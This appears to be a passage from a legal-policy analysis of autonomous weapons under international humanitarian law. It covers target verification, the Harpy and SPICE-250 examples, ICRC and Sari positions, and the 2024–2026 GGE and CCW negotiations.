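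On this reasoning, a force might reduce its obligations by choosing a weapon that detects less. Wood relies on precautions and proportionality to limit such choices, but the provisions he cites on choosing weapons and on excessive harm concern civilians, so they offer little protection to a wounded enemy soldier.

In an insurgency, Wood would have the autonomous weapon hold fire until a person takes a direct part in hostilities, for instance by aiming a weapon at friendly troops. He concedes that a lookout, or someone directing mortar fire by telephone, may be hard to recognise, and that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians. Holding fire until then would spare a farmer who merely carries a rifle. But if the farmer aimed it at a cattle thief, the movement might look the same on camera as an attack, and the autonomous weapon would need information about the cause of the quarrel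 to tell the two apart.

#### What machines can now judge

Winter's second premise is partly out of date, because large AI models in 2026 can do at least part of what judging context involves. They can read an intelligence file, detect that a photograph predates a report, and explain what further evidence would change the assessment.

A strike on the first day of the US-Iran war in 2026 shows where such a capability could help. According to Air Force Times, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval installation, on ground that had once been inside its compound. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence to create the coordinates. Software that matched the building to an old target file would have repeated the error. But the school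 had a public website, which a large model might have found by searching for the building's current use.

Maven already included such a model, Anthropic's Claude, which ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped to identify the school, while former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. Either way, a model's ability to check targets is useful only if someone uses it and acts on the result. Speed also does not guarantee sound judgement. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes a US Air Force experiment in which AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans were not viable.

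The software on a munition is far more limited, with a small processor, the munition's own sensors and perhaps seconds to classify an object. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make less than ten hours of film and question whether it is enough. Running time is a poor measure, since a network would learn far more from 800,000 varied photographs than from ten hours of film of one tank. But however varied the pictures are, the network learns from them what tanks look like, not whether a particular crew has surrendered. A data link could connect the munition to a large model elsewhere, but Ukrainian firms are putting autonomy on drones because jamming cuts such links. Winter's premise therefore remains strong for the munition, although it has weakened for the computers that help prepare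 the strike.

#### Compared with whom?

Trabucco and Heller (2022) object in *Beyond the Ban* that the debate measures machines against an idealised soldier. They describe an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw people cutting grass with sickles near the site of earlier attacks, took them for armed men, and killed one and injured four. All five were girls or young women aged six to seventeen. Experiments have found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands, and soldiers who expect to find an enemy tend to see one. Soldiers also get tired and fear for their lives, which machines do not.

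Trabucco and Heller also cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 US armoured vehicles lost. These shares are high partly because Iraqi forces destroyed so few American vehicles, and they do not measure how often gunners identified targets correctly. For machines, Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that identifies the weapons people carry through a doorway with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. Finding a rifle in a field is much harder, and deciding whether its owner is a fighter is harder still. They acknowledge that nobody had compared soldiers and machines systematically, and propose doing so task by task.

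For cases where machines cannot judge context, they endorse allowing a weapon to select only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful, which they think would "essentially guarantee" compliance with distinction. This settles whether a category is lawful, but the weapon can still misidentify an object as belonging to it. Rocket launchers are unquestionably lawful targets, yet half the objects flagged in the 20-launcher example were not launchers.

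Wood would accept some wrong selections if the alternative were worse. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises uniforms reliably but may mistake a mop for a rifle would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians. Wood argues that the commander directs either weapon at the headquarters, a military objective, so the civilian deaths are judged under the rule of proportionality. In his view, the law would therefore require the drone, because it would do less harm.

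This comparison of outcomes is hard to fault, but the drone selects people one at a time. The commander's certainty about the building is enough for PID if the headquarters is the only target. But if each person the drone selects is a separate target, PID also requires reasonable certainty about the cleaner, whose mop the drone has mistaken for a rifle.

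## Who must verify the target, and when, if a weapon selects it

A commander who sends a drone to hunt for rocket launchers can establish before take-off that launchers are lawful targets, but not that the vehicle the drone will strike half an hour later is a launcher rather than a lorry. PID concerns that particular vehicle, and so does the duty to verify targets in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, which applies to "the objectives to be attacked". Sari shows that courts also look at particular targets. In *Dragomir Milošević*, a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, but the appeals judges examined the status of the people under attack in each incident.

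The duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". During the Protocol's negotiation, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry it out. Under the British manual, the duty now also applies to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, if he has any discretion over how to attack. An autonomous weapon may take over that soldier's task, but a machine cannot bear a legal duty, so a person remains responsible. Lawyers disagree about how much of the verification the weapon may perform and whether the person must finish verifying before activating it.

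### Four elements of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify into four elements. The attacker must gather information about the vehicle and its surroundings, and assess how reliable that information is. The attacker must also decide whether the vehicle is a military objective that the law allows the attacker to strike (legal characterisation), and confirm that the vehicle about to be hit is the one the other findings apply to (individuation).

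In a planned strike, positive identification picks out the particular target just before the attack. Because approvals can go out of date, the Danish and Norwegian manuals require forces to keep reassessing targets on an approved list. Norway also requires them to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify the target when activating a weapon that will select its own target, because there is not yet a particular object to identify. The duty continues until a person or the weapon has identified that object. It is a duty to make an effort, so a mistaken strike does not prove a breach. The negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" correct identification, which Britain considered an unrealistic absolute obligation.

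For a target on an approved list, individuation means matching an object to its file. When a weapon selects the target and nobody has approved a particular vehicle, the weapon can confirm only that a vehicle it finds belongs to the approved class. Unless everything in that class is a lawful target, this does not establish that the vehicle is one.

### Harpy and a weapon modelled on SPICE-250

Israel Aerospace Industries designed the Harpy, a loitering munition, to destroy air-defence radars. Its operators do not need to know where the radars are, but they program a search area. The munition circles there and compares each radar emission it detects with a library of known hostile systems. It dives on a match and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Sari contrasts the Harpy with an anti-radiation missile fired at a radar the operator has already chosen. That missile's seeker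 improves its aim but does not select the target.

The SPICE-250, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is a guided munition whose software learns from images what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the pilot assigns a particular target to each weapon. Rafael lets users decide, through their policies and rules of engagement, whether a weapon that cannot find its target may attack something else. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, ranks those it finds, and tracks its chosen target until impact.

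| Element | Harpy | Weapon modelled on SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Humans compile the signal library; the weapon detects emissions | Humans prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | Humans set the required match; the weapon tests each emission against it | Humans set the required match; the weapon scores each vehicle against learned features |
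| Legal characterisation | Humans decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets | Humans decide this before launch for each class of vehicle |
| Individuation | The weapon matches one emitter to the class and strikes at once | The weapon classifies and ranks vehicles, chooses one and tracks it |

Harpy does only a modest part of the identification because its target class is defined by the radar signals it detects. But a signal can identify a type of radar without showing who owns it. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so a force attacking one side's S-300 radars would also need to know whose radars were in the search area.

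The weapon modelled on SPICE-250 can fail in more ways. It relies on visual proxies, whose weaknesses the previous section described, and it has to keep tracking the same target. If a self-propelled gun drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out, the weapon must not transfer the identification to the tractor. If its software also changed its own target profiles, humans would have approved a profile that the weapon no longer used. Sari says this would blur the line between applying a legal characterisation and making a new one.

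Under both arrangements, humans decide the legal status of a class of objects before launch, and the weapon checks only whether an object belongs to that class. As Sari describes them, neither weapon checks whether a crew has surrendered, although Harpy would not attack a radar crew that had switched off its transmitter.

Other duties also have to wait until the weapon has chosen a target. Nobody can judge whether a strike is proportionate without knowing what the weapon will hit and where. Sari offers three solutions. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which would slow the attack. It could assess proportionality itself, which he thinks is beyond current AI systems. Or engineers could program it to break off the attack whenever a strike might harm civilians or civilian objects, which would severely limit its usefulness.

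### What the ICRC requires before activation

The ICRC takes a different view of timing in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It holds that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon. Landmine law offers some support, because a CCW protocol applies several rules on attacks when a force lays a mine. In the ICRC's view, the user must ensure at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the weapon's area and period of operation, and must allow for any relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable.

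According to the ICRC, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. One reason is that the legal duties fall on people, who remain accountable for them. The other is that an object's legal status depends on context that a general target profile cannot capture. An enemy submarine remains a military objective throughout a patrol, but a civilian truck that the enemy has requisitioned to carry soldiers is one only while it is used that way, and refugees may be driving trucks of the same shape.

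People are even harder to verify as targets. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target if he is aiding the enemy, but not if he only wants to sell them. Wood argued that a weapon need only recognise a clear expression of surrender, but the ICRC points out that states disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may also look to a sensor much like one preparing to fire.

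The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those designed or used to target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It thinks the second group is likely to include weapons whose targeting changes through machine learning after activation. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would also limit how long these weapons operate, the area they cover and the number of targets they engage. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise them and be able to deactivate them in time. Otherwise they would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves.

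Most of these limits resemble current practice. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and with a person supervising. Landmines are the exception. The ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but Sari excludes them because they only react to whatever sets them off.

### Sari's objection

Sari objects that the ICRC's position is impossible to follow. If only humans may make the legal assessments, and verification requires assessing the particular object, then humans would have to assess an object the weapon has not yet found. Either every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe, or machines may make some legal assessments. He also doubts that technical tasks can be separated from legal ones, since a weapon that matches a signal to a profile is already performing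 part of the duty to verify.

He also finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification for humans. The French text refers to "ceux qui" plan or decide upon an attack, which he says is not confined to natural persons. This is weak support, since only people planned attacks when the Protocol was adopted in 1977. His argument about doubt is better. The Protocol specifies what must happen when there is doubt but not who must assess it, so a weapon that holds fire whenever a match falls below a suitable threshold follows the rule. Whether it holds fire often enough depends on its design.

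The ICRC has a reply to the objection that users cannot classify an object they have not found. It asks them instead to ensure that anything able to trigger a strike would be lawful to attack. For example, if a navy knows that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, it knows that any vessel the weapon selects will be one. The zones in *Milošević* were different because civilians lived in them.

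The ICRC's limits would also raise the base rate. In the earlier example, 49 per cent of the drone's flags were right when 20 of 1,000 vehicles were launchers. If 900 were launchers, the same software would correctly flag 855 of them and wrongly flag two of the other 100 vehicles, so 99.8 per cent of its flags would be right. A commander may therefore improve identification more by restricting the search area than an engineer could by improving the software.

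A lorry could still enter the area after launch, which is why the ICRC also wants to limit how long the weapon operates and keep a person supervising it. It says instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, and users must do everything feasible to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. Both sides therefore accept that some duties continue after activation. They also agree that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a force from making better checks. Sari would require human verification where it is feasible and more reliable, other things being equal. The ICRC says the rules may require a different weapon if it would allow a person to intervene and reduce harm to civilians.

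Sari is right that the ICRC's scheme relies on machine identification. Users must understand how the weapon's sensors work and might fail, because it must still distinguish a warship from anything else that enters the area. In practice, Sari and the ICRC disagree about targets whose class does not settle their status, such as the armed man near the insurgent camp or the house that once served as a command post. The ICRC would bar autonomous attacks on both. Sari would allow a machine to perform all four elements if it could verify targets above the threshold of doubt and if the military benefit of using it outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. The tests described earlier do not show that any weapon can meet that threshold for the armed man.

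### Identify, select and engage

States in the GGE have been arguing about the same division of work through a dispute over three verbs. The group's definition would determine which weapons any new rules cover. From 2024, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in successive drafts known as the rolling text. Sari traces how the wording changed.

| Date | Functions in the definition | What it would include, read literally |
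|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Identification, selection or engagement | A weapon with autonomy in any one function, even a homing missile |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Weapons that perform all three functions, and systems that support them |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Weapons that engage autonomously and also identify or select |
| May 2025 | Select and engage | Weapons that do both, with identification treated as part of selection |
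| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | Weapons that do all three, even if people set the parameters of their targets |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | The same weapons, except where people determine the specific target or group of targets |

Some states wanted a broad definition because they feared loopholes. If the definition covers only weapons that perform every function, a weapon could fall outside the rules because a person routinely approves whatever target it proposes. Other states feared that a broad definition would restrict homing missiles and other weapons already in lawful use. In 2025, the states that wanted the definition to join the functions with "and" cited the group's 2019 conclusion as their authority, although that conclusion says "or".

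The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025 because he considered it part of "select". Some delegations objected that these were separate stages of targeting and that merging them might blur the boundary with other weapons. The ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection in 2015, proposed restoring the word. It defined identification as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object to a preset profile. The December draft restored "identify" without that definition, so states agreed to discuss a function whose meaning was not settled.

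Under the draft of 5 June 2026, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose the class of targets or its characteristics, but not if those responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Harpy would therefore count, as would Sari's version of the SPICE-250 that searches for its own targets. A SPICE-250 with an assigned target would not.

The word "group" could create a loophole in the definition. The March draft referred only to "the specific target(s)". The new wording resembles that of a US directive, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups selected by an operator. If "every launcher in this valley" counted as a specific group, a weapon that found and identified the launchers itself could fall outside the definition. To prevent this, the group would have to consist of particular vehicles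 that somebody had already found.

### What states have said about identification and reliability

The United States told the GGE in 2025 that an autonomous weapon, once activated, can do everything needed to engage a target without an operator's intervention. It distinguished these from weapons that lock on after launch, which the operator generally expects to find the target he intends to strike. The US Law of War Manual tells attackers to confirm that a person or object is the intended target, and to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind that assessment. Harpy's operator may have no particular radar in mind. The "honest and genuine belief" the manual requires would then have to rest on what he knows about the class of target, the search area and the weapon's error rate.

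In 2018, Britain used a different test for autonomy. It said that the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, could detect targets that met an operator's parameters but could not both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. Few existing weapons would count as autonomous under that test.

Not all supporters of a treaty have favoured the broadest wording. In 2021 Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a framework leading to a legally binding instrument, and Sari lists their paper among those that broadly followed the three-part formula. In March 2026 Sri Lanka described identifying and selecting as "two distinct steps in the targeting process". Delegations that welcomed the return of "identify" said it brought the text closer to the principle of distinction. It does so only if identification includes determining the target's legal status, because matching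 an object to a profile establishes at most its type.

The June draft also says that critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, without specifying how reliable they must be. It calls for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, but not for constant direct control. Several delegations thought this too vague and said it did not clearly reflect existing law. Another provision requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human". The ICRC could read that as reserving legal assessments for people, whereas on Sari's reading a person might only have to answer for assessments that a machine helped to make. The chair's commentary does not settle which reading is right.

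### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for negotiations grew while the drafting continued. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate based on the rolling text. By August 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW.

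The GGE's 2023 mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune published *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but campaigners were already criticising leading countries for moving too slowly.

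The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November. The ICRC and the UN secretary-general had urged states to conclude negotiations on binding rules by 2026, and on 18 November the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control over the use of force. The parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). They extended the group's drafting work to 2028 and left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). If the group keeps its consensus rule, a single state could block that recommendation.
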